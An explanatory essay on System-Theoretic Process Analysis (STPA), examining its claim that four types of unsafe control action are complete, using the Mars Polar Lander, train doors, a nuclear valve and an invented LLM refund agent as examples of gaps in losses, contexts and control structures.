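# STPA's claim to complete coverage of unsafe control, and how far it holds for AI systems in organizations

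## How STPA works

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method of hazard analysis, which means searching a design for ways it could cause harm before any harm occurs. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she recalls that by about 2000 the safety analyses in common use seemed to her to have little effect on accidents. Leveson and Thomas (2018) explain the method in a handbook for practitioners, using an example from aviation. The analyst draws the system as controllers that give commands and processes that receive them, then checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe. Leveson and Thomas call this list of four provably complete. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes that researchers have recently begun to apply STPA to frontier AI systems, the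 most capable models of the day.

### Accidents in which no part fails

In most older methods, analysts divide the system into components, estimate how likely each one is to fail, and combine the estimates into one for the whole system. Failure modes and effects analysis goes through the components one at a time, while fault tree analysis starts from a loss and traces back the failures that could produce it. Leveson and Thomas grant that this approach worked well enough for electromechanical equipment. But it assumes that a component behaves the same way in the full system as it does when engineers examine it alone, and that failures follow some probability distribution. The second assumption does not hold for software or people.

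STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), Leveson's model of how accidents happen. STAMP treats safety as an emergent property, which means it arises from how the parts of a system interact. Safe spacing between aircraft, for example, depends on all of them. Controls have to keep the parts within limits, which Leveson calls safety constraints, and an accident happens when the controls do not enforce them. The cause may be a broken part, or an interaction between working parts that nobody had thought through.

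The handbook illustrates this with the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that NASA lost in 1999. Its software had to shut off the descent engines at touchdown, which it detected through sensors in the landing legs. As the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors gave off false signals. Engineers knew that this kind of leg caused such signals, but the software requirements did not mention it. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the surface. Leveson and Thomas guess that the omission occurred because the original plan did not have the software running at that point, and the programmers started it early to even out the processor's load.

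*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) traces the same events through a control loop. The computer received a touchdown signal while the spacecraft was still in the air. This made its stored picture of the situation wrong, so it gave the command to disable the engines, which would have been correct on the ground. The lander hit the surface at about 50 miles an hour, although Thomas writes that every component "performed exactly as designed".

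That phrase means only that each part met its specification. According to Warwick, who covered the inquiry for the aviation press, the official report blamed "inadequate software design and test". The tests missed the false signals because technicians had wired the touchdown sensors incorrectly, and nobody repeated the tests with the correct wiring. The sequence of events is also a reconstruction. SpaceNews' *TESTIMONY BEFORE THE HOUSE SCIENCE COMMITTEE* records that the review board found compelling evidence for an early engine shutdown, but had no flight data to confirm it and could not rule out other causes. The handbook omits this caveat. The case is still a useful illustration because the design fault that investigators found was real, whether or not it destroyed the spacecraft.

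In STPA, "control" covers any constraint on behaviour, human or technical. A physical interlock that keeps one valve shut while another is open is a control, and so are a maintenance procedure, a regulator's certificate, an insurance contract and a company's culture. Leveson adds that control need not be rigid, so a manager who sets objectives and leaves the means open is still exercising it. The term "AI control" is narrower in AI safety, where it refers to safeguards that stop an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) points out this difference before applying STPA to such safeguards.

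### The four steps

The analysis begins with losses, which are outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as a death, a failed mission, a leak of sensitive information or a damaged reputation. The analyst then works back from losses to hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in worst-case surroundings. Hazards are limited to what designers can influence. For a nuclear plant, Leveson and Thomas count the release of radioactive material as a hazard but not the direction of the wind, because engineers can prevent a release but can't change the wind. A hazard must also be a state that the system should never enter, so "aircraft in flight" does not qualify. They advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in it, since the hazards are what define that word. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system. For example, if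 the hazard is that aircraft come closer together than the minimum separation, the constraint is that they must keep that separation.

Next the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of controllers, the processes they control and the links between them. A controller is a person, team, program or AI model that issues commands to constrain a process. These commands, called control actions, run downward in the diagram. Feedback, the information a controller receives about the process, runs upward. Many components in the middle of the diagram are both controllers and controlled processes. For example, the automation in an aircraft commands the brakes and takes commands from the crew.

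Every controller has a process model, which is its beliefs about the state of the process it controls, and a control algorithm, which is how it chooses actions based on those beliefs. These may be a pilot's mental picture and procedures or a thermostat's stored temperature and rule. Leveson takes four conditions for control from control theory. The controller needs a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it, and a model of it. The analyst can use these conditions to work out what feedback the design requires. For example, an aircraft's brake controller that must pulse the brakes during a skid has to detect the skid, so it needs feedback on wheel speeds.

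An arrow in the diagram represents a channel for commands or information. It does not guarantee that anyone will use the channel well or obey the commands sent through it. Not every influence counts as control. A pilot who declares an emergency triggers a response from the air traffic controllers but has no authority over them, so Leveson and Thomas treat the declaration as feedback. Sometimes the diagram alone reveals a flaw, such as a controller that must make a decision but has no feedback to base it on.

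In the third step the analyst takes each control action in turn and looks for unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action, given or withheld, that leads to a hazard in a particular context and worst-case surroundings. It can take four forms:

1. The controller does not give the command, and this leads to a hazard.
2. The controller gives the command, and this leads to a hazard.
3. The controller gives a potentially safe command too early, too late or in the wrong order.
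4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The handbook illustrates these with an automatic brake on an airliner. The brake controller may fail to brake after landing, brake during a normal takeoff, start braking too late after touchdown, or stop braking before the aircraft has slowed to taxiing speed. A command of the wrong size or direction, such as braking too weakly, counts as the second form. The fourth applies only to commands that have a duration.

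Context means the actual conditions under which the action is unsafe. Whether braking is dangerous depends on whether the aircraft is landing or taking off, so each UCA has to state the context, along with the controller, the form, the command and the hazard that may follow. Leveson and Thomas insist that the context describe the true conditions. "The controller brakes when it wrongly believes the aircraft is landing" is a badly written UCA because the mistaken belief is a cause, and analysts identify causes in a later step. They also tell analysts to record a UCA even where a backup exists, since in the worst case the backup may not work. Analysts then convert each UCA into a constraint, as they do with hazards, but this constraint applies to a single controller. For example, the brake controller must not brake during a normal takeoff.

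The last step is to write loss scenarios, which describe what can cause an unsafe control action or cause a correct one to be badly executed. The handbook lists four reasons a controller may act unsafely: it breaks down physically, its control algorithm is flawed, another controller gives it an unsafe instruction, or its process model does not match reality. In one of the handbook's scenarios, the wheels of a landing aircraft briefly stop turning while the anti-skid system is working. The brake controller reads a wheel speed of zero, registers the aircraft as stationary, and does not brake. A correct braking command may be badly executed on a wet runway, where the wheels can slide over the water so that the aircraft does not slow.

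Leveson and Thomas warn against shortening such accounts to a list of factors like "sensor failure", because a list hides how the factors combine. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) applies the lander's lesson to AI: every component in a loop may operate properly while the surroundings and the state of the system still produce an unsafe control action. To cover security as well as safety, the analyst also asks at each point how an adversary could cause the same flaw.

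### A refund agent as a running example

In this invented example, an online retailer uses an LLM agent to handle refunds. An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task by calling tools, running code or instructing other agents. The retailer's agent reads customers' messages and order records, decides whether the retailer owes a refund, and pays it through the payment system. If the refund is above a set limit, a shift supervisor must approve it before the agent pays. An operations team maintains the agent, and an outside company supplies its model.

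The retailer's managers name two losses. L-1 is that the retailer loses money, and L-2 is that customers lose money. Two hazards follow:

- H-1: The refund system pays out money that the retailer does not owe [L-1].
- H-2: The refund system holds back money that the retailer owes, beyond the promised date [L-2].

H-1 need not end in a loss, since some people would send the money back. In worst-case surroundings they have already spent it.

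The control structure has four controllers, with the one furthest from the payments at the top.

| Controller | Control actions | What it controls | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | Ship a model update | The model inside the agent | Fault reports from the operations team |
| Operations team | Set the refund limit; edit the agent's instructions | The agent | Weekly refund totals and customer complaints |
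| Shift supervisor | Approve a large refund; suspend the agent | The agent | A queue of large refunds; a screen with the number of refunds and customers' ratings |
| Refund agent | Issue refund | The payment system | Payment confirmations |

The agent is a controller of the payment system and a controlled process for everyone above it. Customers' messages affect what the agent does, but customers do not appear as controllers because they have no authority over it. Their messages and the order records enter the diagram as other input, a category that Leveson and Thomas reserve for information that is neither a command nor feedback.

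The analyst must consider each of the six control actions under four types, which makes 24 questions. The number of UCAs may be larger or smaller than 24, since one question can produce several and another none. The answers for "suspend the agent" might be as follows.

| Type | Unsafe control actions for "suspend the agent" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The supervisor does not suspend the agent while it is paying refunds that the retailer does not owe [H-1] |
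| Given | The supervisor suspends the agent while it is working correctly and no staff are free to process refunds by hand [H-2] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The supervisor suspends the agent more than ten minutes after it starts paying refunds that the retailer does not owe [H-1]. The supervisor suspends the agent before it has handed its open cases to staff [H-2] |
| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | The supervisor lifts the suspension before the operations team has corrected the fault [H-1]. The supervisor keeps the suspension in place after the correction, with no staff processing refunds [H-2] |

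The ten-minute figure is a placeholder. A real retailer would calculate its own from how fast the agent can pay and how much money the retailer could afford to lose.

The last row has entries because this suspension lasts for as long as the supervisor keeps it on. In the handbook's closest parallel, a flight crew powers off a faulty brake controller, and Leveson and Thomas mark the fourth type "not applicable" because powering off is a single command with no duration. The danger of leaving the unit off too long is covered under the separate power-on command. If the retailer had built separate suspend and resume buttons, the entries in the last row would likewise move to "resume", as a command given too early or too late, and the count would rise from 24 questions to 28.

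The analyst turns the late suspension into a safety constraint by stating what must happen instead. The shift supervisor must suspend the agent within ten minutes of when it starts paying refunds the retailer does not owe.

A loss scenario then has to explain how a competent supervisor could break that constraint. Suppose that the supplier ships a model update, after which the agent interprets the returns policy more generously and refunds customers who have not yet sent their goods back. Each payment is below the limit, so none reaches the approval queue. The supervisor's screen shows a normal number of refunds, because the extra payments fall on a quiet day, and customers' ratings go up, so the supervisor's process model is still that the agent is working well. The supervisor suspends the agent only the next morning, after the warehouse compares the refunds with the parcels it has received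 and finds the mistake. By then some of the money cannot be recovered. The screen, the queue and the limit all worked as the retailer had specified, but the supervisor had no feedback on whether the refunds were owed. The scenario therefore gives the designers a requirement that the screen must compare refunds with returned goods often enough for the supervisor to act within ten minutes.

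## The four types of unsafe control action and what their completeness proves

Among the common questions in their handbook, Leveson and Thomas consider whether analysts need a fifth type of unsafe control action. They answer that the four categories "are provably complete—there is no other category of unsafe control action", and give no proof beside the statement. In the handbook's introduction, Leveson makes a broader claim: because STPA covers software and human operators, the analysis "includes all potential causal factors in losses". A reader who puts the two statements together may conclude that an analyst who follows the steps will find all the unsafe control relevant to the stated losses. That conclusion is the coverage claim, and it depends on five premises:

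1. The losses and hazards on the analyst's list are all the ones that matter.
2. The control structure contains every relevant controller, control action and feedback path.
3. The four types exhaust the ways in which a control action can be unsafe.
4. The analyst considers every context that makes an action unsafe.
5. The analyst finds the causes of each unsafe action.

The words "provably complete" apply only to premise 3, but the coverage claim needs all five premises. For example, if the analyst leaves a controller out of the diagram, its commands never reach the table of UCAs. The causes also lack a formal structure like that of the UCAs, although Thomas (2025) aims to supply one in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, partly so that reviewers can find gaps.

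### Why there is no fifth type

The missing proof starts with one command in one situation, which the controller either gives or does not give. If not giving it leads to a hazard, the type is "not given". If giving it leads to a hazard, the analyst asks whether the same command would have been safe at another moment or in another order. If so, the problem is timing. If the timing was right but the command went on for too long or stopped too soon, the problem is duration. Every remaining case goes under "given". The list is exhaustive because the controller must either give the command or not, and "given" includes every hazardous command that the timing and duration types do not cover.

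This is why a command of the wrong size or direction falls under "given". Leveson and Thomas divide "given" into three subcategories: contexts where the command may never be safe, where too much or too little of it is unsafe, and where its direction is unsafe. The last two apply only to commands that specify an amount or a direction.

A wrong recipient fits the handbook's subcategories less neatly. Suppose the retailer's refund agent pays the correct sum to the wrong customer. The payment is neither too large nor too small, and "direction" doesn't describe the mistake well. Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, says in a footnote that the description of a UCA may need a destination if a controller can send the same command to several entities. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* gives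 "incorrectly specified" as its example of an unsafe command under "given", which is broad enough to include a wrong recipient, a wrong currency or a wrong file name. The error therefore fits in the table, but an analyst who works only from the handbook's subcategories might not think of it.

The four types also overlap. If a supervisor suspends the agent ten minutes late, for ten minutes the supervisor has not suspended it. Thomas notes that some other techniques treat "too early" and "too late" as special cases of giving or not giving a command. He keeps them separate because analysts find more causes of accidents when the headings are explicit. His formal definition of a UCA has only two types, provided and not provided. *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024), which translates UCAs into a logical notation for statements about time, starts from the same two types and adds timing as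 a refinement of each.

Duration also doesn't apply when stopping is a separate command, as with separate suspend and resume buttons for the refund agent. Thomas's example of a train door controller has separate stop commands too, for four in total: open, stop opening, close and stop closing.

The completeness of the four types follows from how Leveson and Thomas define them. Establishing it doesn't require studying an aircraft or a refund system, and it holds even for a control structure that is missing half its controllers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* uses the same four types for AI, and the proof still applies because it doesn't depend on what the controller is.

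STPA's history shows that this kind of completeness guarantees little in practice. In early applications, analysts did not ask whether a command had lasted too long. According to Thomas, that question was added to the list in 2011, after a more systematic procedure turned up UCAs that analysts had not found before. Yet the shorter list was already logically exhaustive, since a command that lasts too long is a command that the controller gave and that led to a hazard. Analysts had a category for these cases and still missed them. The four types are useful because they prompt analysts to ask questions, and only experience can show whether they prompt enough of them.

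The four types remind the analyst to ask what happens if the controller does nothing, which is easy to forget. They also let a reviewer check that the analyst has considered each type for every command, without repeating the whole analysis.

Baumgart and Punnekkat argue in *Identifying hazardous system behaviour* that STPA considers one control action at a time and so cannot find dangers that come from combinations of actions, cascading failures or changes of state. Their objection comes from work on driverless vehicles in a quarry, where a central system runs the fleet but a human operator can take over a single vehicle by remote control. Two machines may have inconsistent information about the overall situation, or a series of messages that all look correct may leave each machine waiting for another.

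Leveson and Thomas allow the context of an unsafe control action (UCA) to include earlier actions and the states of controllers, so an analyst can write that the central system hands over a vehicle while no operator is connected to it. Baumgart and Punnekkat found almost exactly this danger with ordinary STPA. But an analyst could apply all four types without considering whether an operator is connected. Coverage of this danger therefore depends on premise 4, the claim that the analyst considers every relevant context.

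### A formal method for finding contexts

When Thomas wrote his thesis, analysts had only the four types to guide them, and he calls the way they identified UCAs ad hoc. He complains, among other things, that UCAs were worded vaguely. An engineer can't tell what to prevent from "the robotic arm captures the space vehicle too early," but can from "the arm captures the vehicle while its thrusters are on," which expresses the timing as a fact about the situation.

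Thomas defines a UCA as a set of four elements, written (SC, T, CA, Co):

- SC is the source controller, which may be a person or a machine.
- T is the type, either "provided" or "not provided".
- CA is the control action.
- Co is the context.

In "the door controller provides the open-door command while the train is moving", the context is that the train is moving. Thomas breaks contexts into variables and values. "Train motion" is a variable, and "stopped" and "moving" are its values. A full context gives one value to each variable. A combination of controller, type, action and context is a UCA only if it can cause one of the listed hazards.

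With these definitions, a computer can produce every combination of controller, type, action and context. It usually can't judge which ones are hazardous, because early in a project no complete model of the system exists. Engineers make that judgement. Thomas calls this a "trimming exercise" in which they remove the harmless combinations and never need to add one. When a command is safe in a given context, they also check whether it would be hazardous if it came too early or too late.

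The engineers ask two questions about each context: whether giving the command would be hazardous, and whether withholding it would be. The train doors in Thomas's example have three hazards: the doors close on a person in the doorway, the doors open while the train is moving or not at a platform, and people cannot get out in an emergency. Thomas condenses his answers for the command to open the doors into five rows.

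| Train | Emergency | Position | Is opening hazardous? | Is opening too late hazardous? | Is not opening hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Yes | Yes | No |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stopped | No | Not aligned with the platform | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stopped | No | Aligned with the platform | No | No | Only if a person is in the doorway |

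The two sets of answers make a further check possible. Let HP mean that providing a command in a context causes a hazard, and HNP that not providing it does. For every controller, command and context, and for any two hazards H1 and H2 on the list, a sound design must satisfy this rule:

HP(H1, SC, CA, Co) ⇒ ¬HNP(H2, SC, CA, Co)

If giving the command is hazardous, then withholding it must not be. If both are hazardous, the controller has no safe choice, and the designers have to change something else in the system.

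Thomas's clearest case is a valve in a nuclear power plant. Closing it isolates a steam generator, which stops a leak from spreading but also removes a means of cooling the reactor. He defines 16 contexts using four yes-or-no conditions: a ruptured steam generator tube, a leaking feedwater pipe, a leaking steam line, and adequate backup cooling. In seven of these contexts, there is a rupture or leak and the backup cooling is inadequate, so closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous. Thomas suggests that leaving the valve open for some cooling may be best while operators look for a solution, and he asks specialists to review that assumption. An engineer who considered leaks and backup cooling separately could easily overlook the conflict.

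However, the check is only as reliable as the answers that go into it. Thomas describes an emergency on a moving train as another conflict, because opening the doors could throw people out and keeping them closed could trap them. But in his table of withheld commands, whose answers appear in the last column above, he treats keeping the doors closed on a moving train as safe, so a computer working from those answers would find no conflict.

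### Counting the contexts

A fuller version of the train example appears in a set of slides by Thomas, *Generating Executable Software Requirements through Hazard Analysis*. It has five variables:

| Variable | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Door position | Fully open, fully closed, partially open, unknown | 4 |
| Door obstruction | Person in doorway, no person in doorway, unknown | 3 |
| Train position | Aligned with platform, not aligned, unknown | 3 |
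| Train motion | Stopped, moving, unknown | 3 |
| Emergency | None, evacuation required, unknown | 3 |

There are 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 324 contexts. For each one, the engineers must judge separately whether it is hazardous to give the command, give it too early, give it too late or withhold it. That makes 1,296 judgements for one command and 5,184 for all four. In practice they can group contexts, as the five-row table does by marking some variables as irrelevant. Thomas also proposes rules for filling in large tables automatically.

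Most of these contexts include the value "unknown". Without it, there are 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 48. "Unknown" describes what the controller knows, but the handbook calls for contexts that describe the true state of the system, and a real train is always either moving or stopped. The longer list is still useful because designers have to decide what the controller should do when a sensor gives no reading.

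Suppose some platforms are shorter than the train. The analysis then needs a sixth variable, which Thomas's example does not have, with three values: the platform reaches every door, it does not, or the controller does not know. This raises the number of contexts to 972 and makes one of the old answers wrong. In the five-row table, opening the doors is safe when the train has stopped at a platform and there is no emergency. But if the last carriage extends beyond the platform, its doors open where there is no platform, which is one of the listed hazards.

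The procedure would not have revealed this. With five variables, the engineers can answer every question and find no contradiction. The conflict check does not help because it only compares answers about contexts already on the list. The same is true if they forget a variable that Thomas includes. Without "emergency" there are 108 contexts, the procedure runs to its end, and the danger of opening the doors too late in a fire never comes up. An engineer might ask whether "aligned" means the whole train, but that question would come from knowing about railways, not from the procedure.

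The slides have a small gap of this kind. Thomas lists a UCA in which the controller does not open the doors while they are closing on someone and the train is stopped, but "closing" is not among the values for door position. The nearest match is "partially open" with a person in the doorway, which is equally true of doors that are opening to let the person out. A computer combining the listed values could not have produced the UCA as Thomas states it. He evidently knew that doors close on people and wrote it in. Adding "closing" as a fifth value for door position would raise the number of contexts from 324 to 405.

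Thomas is right that engineers only need to trim the list, as long as they start from a complete set of variables and values. He accepts this condition in the thesis, writing that the approach is "not infallible" and relies on the user to identify the relevant variables and values. He argues that every method of hazard analysis requires this, and that people do it better when they do it openly. That seems right, because a written list of variables gives a colleague something specific to criticise.

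Thomas also suggests starting the list from the hazards. Thomas (2012), an earlier report with the same title as the thesis, defines the variables as those "referenced in" the hazards. The thesis changes this to "relevant to", which leaves more to judgement. The stricter wording suits the train doors, whose hazards refer to a doorway, a platform, movement and an emergency. It would not work for the nuclear valve, whose hazards are a release of radioactive material, an overheated reactor, equipment operating beyond its limits and a reactor shutdown. None of these refers to a ruptured tube or a leaking pipe. Thomas gets those variables from the purpose of the valve and a description of the plant.

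For harder cases he recommends starting with broad variables and breaking them down into detailed ones. In a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam, one hazard is that the beam strikes the wrong part of the patient. The broad variables are the area the beam is about to strike and the areas it must avoid. The first depends on the beam's aim and the patient's position, which in turn depends on where the table is and how the patient is lying on it. This keeps each detail connected to a hazard, but someone still has to know what the patient's position depends on.

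At the broadest level, whether the refund agent should pay depends on one variable, whether the retailer owes the money. Its two values cover every case, so an analyst cannot miss a context. But the agent cannot directly observe whether the money is owed, so engineers cannot build anything from this variable alone. The retailer's team therefore breaks it down into four yes-or-no questions: whether the goods have come back, whether they came back in time, whether the amount matches the order, and whether the agent has already paid a refund. These give 16 contexts, and the team marks payment as safe only in the one where the goods came back in time, the amount matches and no refund has been paid.

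A customer tired of waiting may meanwhile have asked their bank to reverse the original card payment. If the bank has done so, the retailer pays twice. The retailer's payments department would know about such reversals, but nothing in the 16 rows would lead the team to ask about them.

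## What the analyst must supply: losses, hazards and the control structure

If an analyst forgets a variable, the analysis misses some contexts for one command. Forgetting a loss or a controller is worse, because the table of UCAs then omits a whole kind of harm or a whole set of commands. The coverage claim assumes that the losses and hazards are complete (premise 1) and that the control structure is complete (premise 2). Either premise can be false even in a system that never changes.

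### Choosing losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas have stakeholders choose the losses before the analysis begins. The analyst identifies the stakeholders, such as users, producers, customers and operators, asks what each group values, and turns each answer into a loss. For example, a group that values a fleet of usable aircraft contributes "loss of aircraft". Managers, regulations or customers may also dictate the list. A loss must not name a component or a cause, such as brake failure, and the analyst should record any loss that the stakeholders deliberately exclude.

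Any outcome that any stakeholder finds unacceptable can go on the list of losses, but the procedure doesn't specify who the stakeholders are. In the refund example, only the retailer's managers named losses, and both of their losses are about money. A customer might have added a third loss, L-3, in which strangers learn what the customer bought and where they live. Without L-3, the analysis has no hazard of disclosing personal data, so the refund agent sending one customer's order record to another would not count as a UCA. The managers may have had a reason to leave L-3 out, perhaps because another team handles privacy. A reviewer can dispute that reason if the managers write it down, but if they forgot L-3, the reviewer has to notice the gap unaided.

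STPA gives the analyst a little more help with hazards. In an optional step, Leveson and Thomas refine a hazard into sub-hazards by asking what the system has to control to prevent it. For an aircraft that comes too close to objects on the ground, the answers are deceleration, acceleration and steering, which they expand into ten sub-hazards. The retailer's team could ask the same about H-1, in which the refund system pays out money the retailer does not owe. The answers would include the amount, the number of payments and the account that receives them. This step can reveal things the team had not planned to control, but only for hazards already on the list.

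The analyst also decides where the system ends. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and recommend a boundary around the parts over which designers have some control. The retailer cannot alter the model inside its agent, because the model belongs to an outside supplier. But it can negotiate a contract that requires notice of updates, and it can change suppliers. The advice therefore allows an analyst to put the supplier inside the boundary if contracts count as control, or outside it if only engineering does.

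If the supplier is outside the system boundary, its updates are part of the environment, like the weather around a nuclear plant. STPA assumes a worst-case environment, so in principle the analyst should allow for the worst update the supplier could ship. This protects the retailer only if the analyst remembers to consider updates.

### Four kinds of omission

If the analyst leaves out the model supplier as a controller, the refund system's 24 questions fall to 20. The analyst can answer all 20 and the table will look complete, but it will lack the four questions about the command to ship a model update.

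| Type | What the analyst would have found for "ship a model update" |
|---|---|
| Not given | The supplier does not ship a correction while the agent is misreading the returns policy [H-1] |
| Given | The supplier ships an update that interprets the returns policy more generously than the retailer does [H-1] |
| Too early, too late or out of order | The supplier ships an update before the operations team has tested it against the returns policy [H-1, H-2] |
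| Stopped too soon or lasting too long | Not applicable, because shipping an update is a single command with no duration |

The analyst might still find updates in the last step of STPA, when looking for reasons the agent pays refunds that the retailer does not owe. One possible reason is a flawed control algorithm, and a curious analyst would ask how it became flawed. Even then, the update appears only as a cause of the agent's behaviour. The supplier is given no constraint, such as a duty to wait for the retailer's tests, because STPA derives a controller's constraints from that controller's own UCAs.

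A diagram can show every controller and still omit an action that one of them can take. Suppose the payment system also lets the agent change the account that receives a customer's refunds. An impostor writes in the customer's name, the agent changes the account, and the next refund goes to the impostor. The analyst may find this danger by asking whether "issue refund" could pay the wrong person. But none of the questions covers when changing an account is itself unsafe, because that action is not in the table. Adding it would raise the number of questions from 24 to 28. The sub-hazard exercise could have prompted the team to add it, since the receiving account is something the system has to control.

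Before a holiday sale, the retailer's sales director sends the operations team an informal message asking that the agent be lenient with unhappy customers, and someone on the team edits the agent's instructions. Leveson and Thomas associate control with authority and supervision, and the sales director has neither over the operations team. By their test, the message is at most "other information", which the analyst can draw as a horizontal arrow. An analyst who works from the organization chart, or from a list of who has permission to change the software, will not draw it.

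**Detail hidden by abstraction.** Leveson and Thomas recommend starting with a few large boxes. Two or three pilots become one flight crew, and a climb manoeuvre stands for all the switches and levers involved. The retailer's operations team is a box of this kind. Suppose one engineer on the team raises the refund limit, thinking that the agent's instructions require proof that the goods have been returned. A colleague deletes that requirement, thinking that the low limit will contain any damage. The analyst can still write the UCA: the team raises the limit while the instructions do not require proof of return. But the cause is that two people's process models differ, and the diagram shows only one box with one process model. This is the easiest of the four omissions to repair, because the box is already on the diagram and the analyst can divide it into smaller ones.

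Expanding every box in a control structure would still leave some details out. The structure shows commands and information, and Leveson and Thomas note that it does not usually capture physical relationships, such as how close components are to each other or how a fire spreads. Their handbook describes a 2013 accident in which a lithium-ion battery on an aircraft malfunctioned and the system for clearing smoke from the cabin could not open its valves, because the malfunction had also shut down the unit that powered them. A control structure would not usually show a shared power source, which is neither a command nor feedback. The retailer would have a similar problem if the supervisor's screen and the suspend button ran on the same server.

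### Mislabelled links and absent links

Beginners often find it hard to decide who controls whom. Leveson and Thomas say that mistakes about this "usually do not have a significant impact" on the results. In their example, an analyst records a control action as feedback. The analyst therefore leaves it out of the third step of STPA and does not consider there what would happen if the command were missing or late. But the fourth step covers missing and late feedback, so the analyst finds the same scenarios then.

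This works in the refund example. If the analyst treats the supervisor's approval of a large refund as feedback, that is, as information that a payment has clearance, the four questions about approval disappear from the table. Missing and mistaken approvals return to the analysis later, when the analyst has to explain why the agent might handle a refund wrongly. The agent might fail to pay a large refund that the retailer owes because the approval never arrived, or pay a refund that the retailer does not owe because the supervisor approved it by mistake.

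Mislabeling a link may make the analysis less thorough. STPA examines a controller's process model and the feedback behind it, so an analyst who sees the supervisor as a controller will ask what the screen showed when the supervisor approved the refund. An analyst who sees the supervisor only as a source of information may stop at "wrong approval". The handbook's "usually" allows for this, and the reply seems right for mislabeled links.

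Leveson and Thomas's reply depends on the approval appearing in the diagram, as either a command or feedback. If the analyst leaves out the supplier, the model update does not appear as either, and the analyst has no arrow to examine in the fourth step. The same goes for the change of account and the sales director's message. Leveson and Thomas do not claim that their reply covers such omissions, since it is about who controls whom. It therefore does not defend premise 2.

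### What later steps can recover

The handbook's second reply is that STPA is iterative. An analysis can begin with one controller, one control action and one controlled process, and Leveson and Thomas expect the later steps to uncover missing feedback, missing controls and other gaps. Analysts find most of these gaps through two parts of the method.

The analyst gives each controller responsibility for its share of the safety constraints, then checks that the controller gets the feedback it needs to meet them. In the refund example, this check would show, before the agent had paid anyone, that the supervisor's screen was missing information the supervisor needed.

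The other is the rule that every UCA must trace to a hazard. If a UCA leads to none of the listed hazards, Leveson and Thomas advise adding or revising a hazard. Suppose the analyst realizes that a careless edit to the agent's instructions could make the agent quote a full order record to anyone who asks. Nobody loses money, so the danger fits neither H-1 nor H-2. The analyst adds a hazard for disclosed data, along with the loss L-3.

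For this to happen, the analyst has to recognize a harm that is not on the list. Thomas's formal definition makes that harder, because it admits only UCAs that can cause a listed hazard. An engineer who used that definition to trim a computer-generated table would remove the careless edit as harmless. The tracing rule is a useful habit because it helps people who already suspect that something is wrong, but it gives only weak assurance that premise 1 holds.

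An analyst can follow both parts of the method and still miss the supplier. In the version with 20 questions, every remaining controller can have responsibilities, commands and feedback, and every UCA can trace to a hazard. Iteration tends to reveal gaps next to something the analyst has already drawn, but it is much less likely to reveal a missing controller if the other loops are intact without it.

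### Ways of checking the structure

Leveson and Thomas provide a short review list for control structures. Labels should describe the information sent rather than the hardware that carries it, and should not be vague words like "command". Every physical process should normally have a controller. Reviewers should look for conflicts and gaps among responsibilities, and check that each responsibility has the control actions and feedback it needs.

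The item about responsibilities is the most likely to reveal that the supplier is missing from the control structure. A reviewer might propose making the operations team responsible for rechecking the agent's reading of the returns policy whenever the model changes. The team would then need to know when the model changes, and only the supplier can tell them. These steps follow almost mechanically once the responsibility is written down, but the reviewer has to think of model changes first.

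A reviewer can also compare the control structure with a document. *Safety-driven early concept analysis and development* (Fleming, 2015), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, presents STECA (Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis), a method for projects that have little design detail to analyse. STECA begins with a concept of operations, a plain-language account of how a future system is meant to work. *Including Safety during Early Development Phases of Future Air Traffic Management Concepts* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015) applies STECA to a plan for American airspace in which aircraft would follow computed paths that specify where they should be at each moment.

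For each passage of the text, the analyst identifies the subject, classifies it as a controller, actuator, controlled process or sensor, describes its behaviour in that role, and gives a reason for the classification. According to one passage in the airspace plan, the aircraft and the ground both monitor whether the aircraft is keeping to its path. Fleming and Leveson classify this monitoring as two sensors, one on board and one on the ground. The analyst then places each item in a standard control loop and joins the loops into a control structure.

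*Integrating Systems Safety into Systems Engineering during Concept Development* (Fleming and Leveson, 2015), a set of slides, lays out the loop as a form with 15 entries. For the airborne loop, the monitoring passage fills in four: the controller, the controlled process, the sensor and the process model. The other 11, including the control algorithm and the control actions, are blank. Later passages may fill them in, and the analyst then asks whoever wrote the plan about any that are still blank.

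With the structure complete, the analyst asks six questions:

1. Are the control loops complete?
2. Does some controller have each of the safety responsibilities?
3. Do a controller's other responsibilities conflict with its safety responsibilities?
4. Do several controllers have the same safety responsibility?
5. Do several controllers need a process model of the same process?
6. Is one controller responsible for several processes, and if so, how do those processes affect each other?

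The third question revealed a conflict in the airspace plan. Air traffic controllers had to keep aircraft apart and also keep each aircraft on its assigned path. These duties conflict when a second aircraft is in the way of one that must return to its path. Fleming and Leveson therefore required that separation take precedence, and that its alert be more prominent when both alerts go off together. They also noticed that a flight crew could receive approved paths from both air traffic control and the airline's operations centre. One remedy they suggest is for the airline to stop negotiating paths for active flights.

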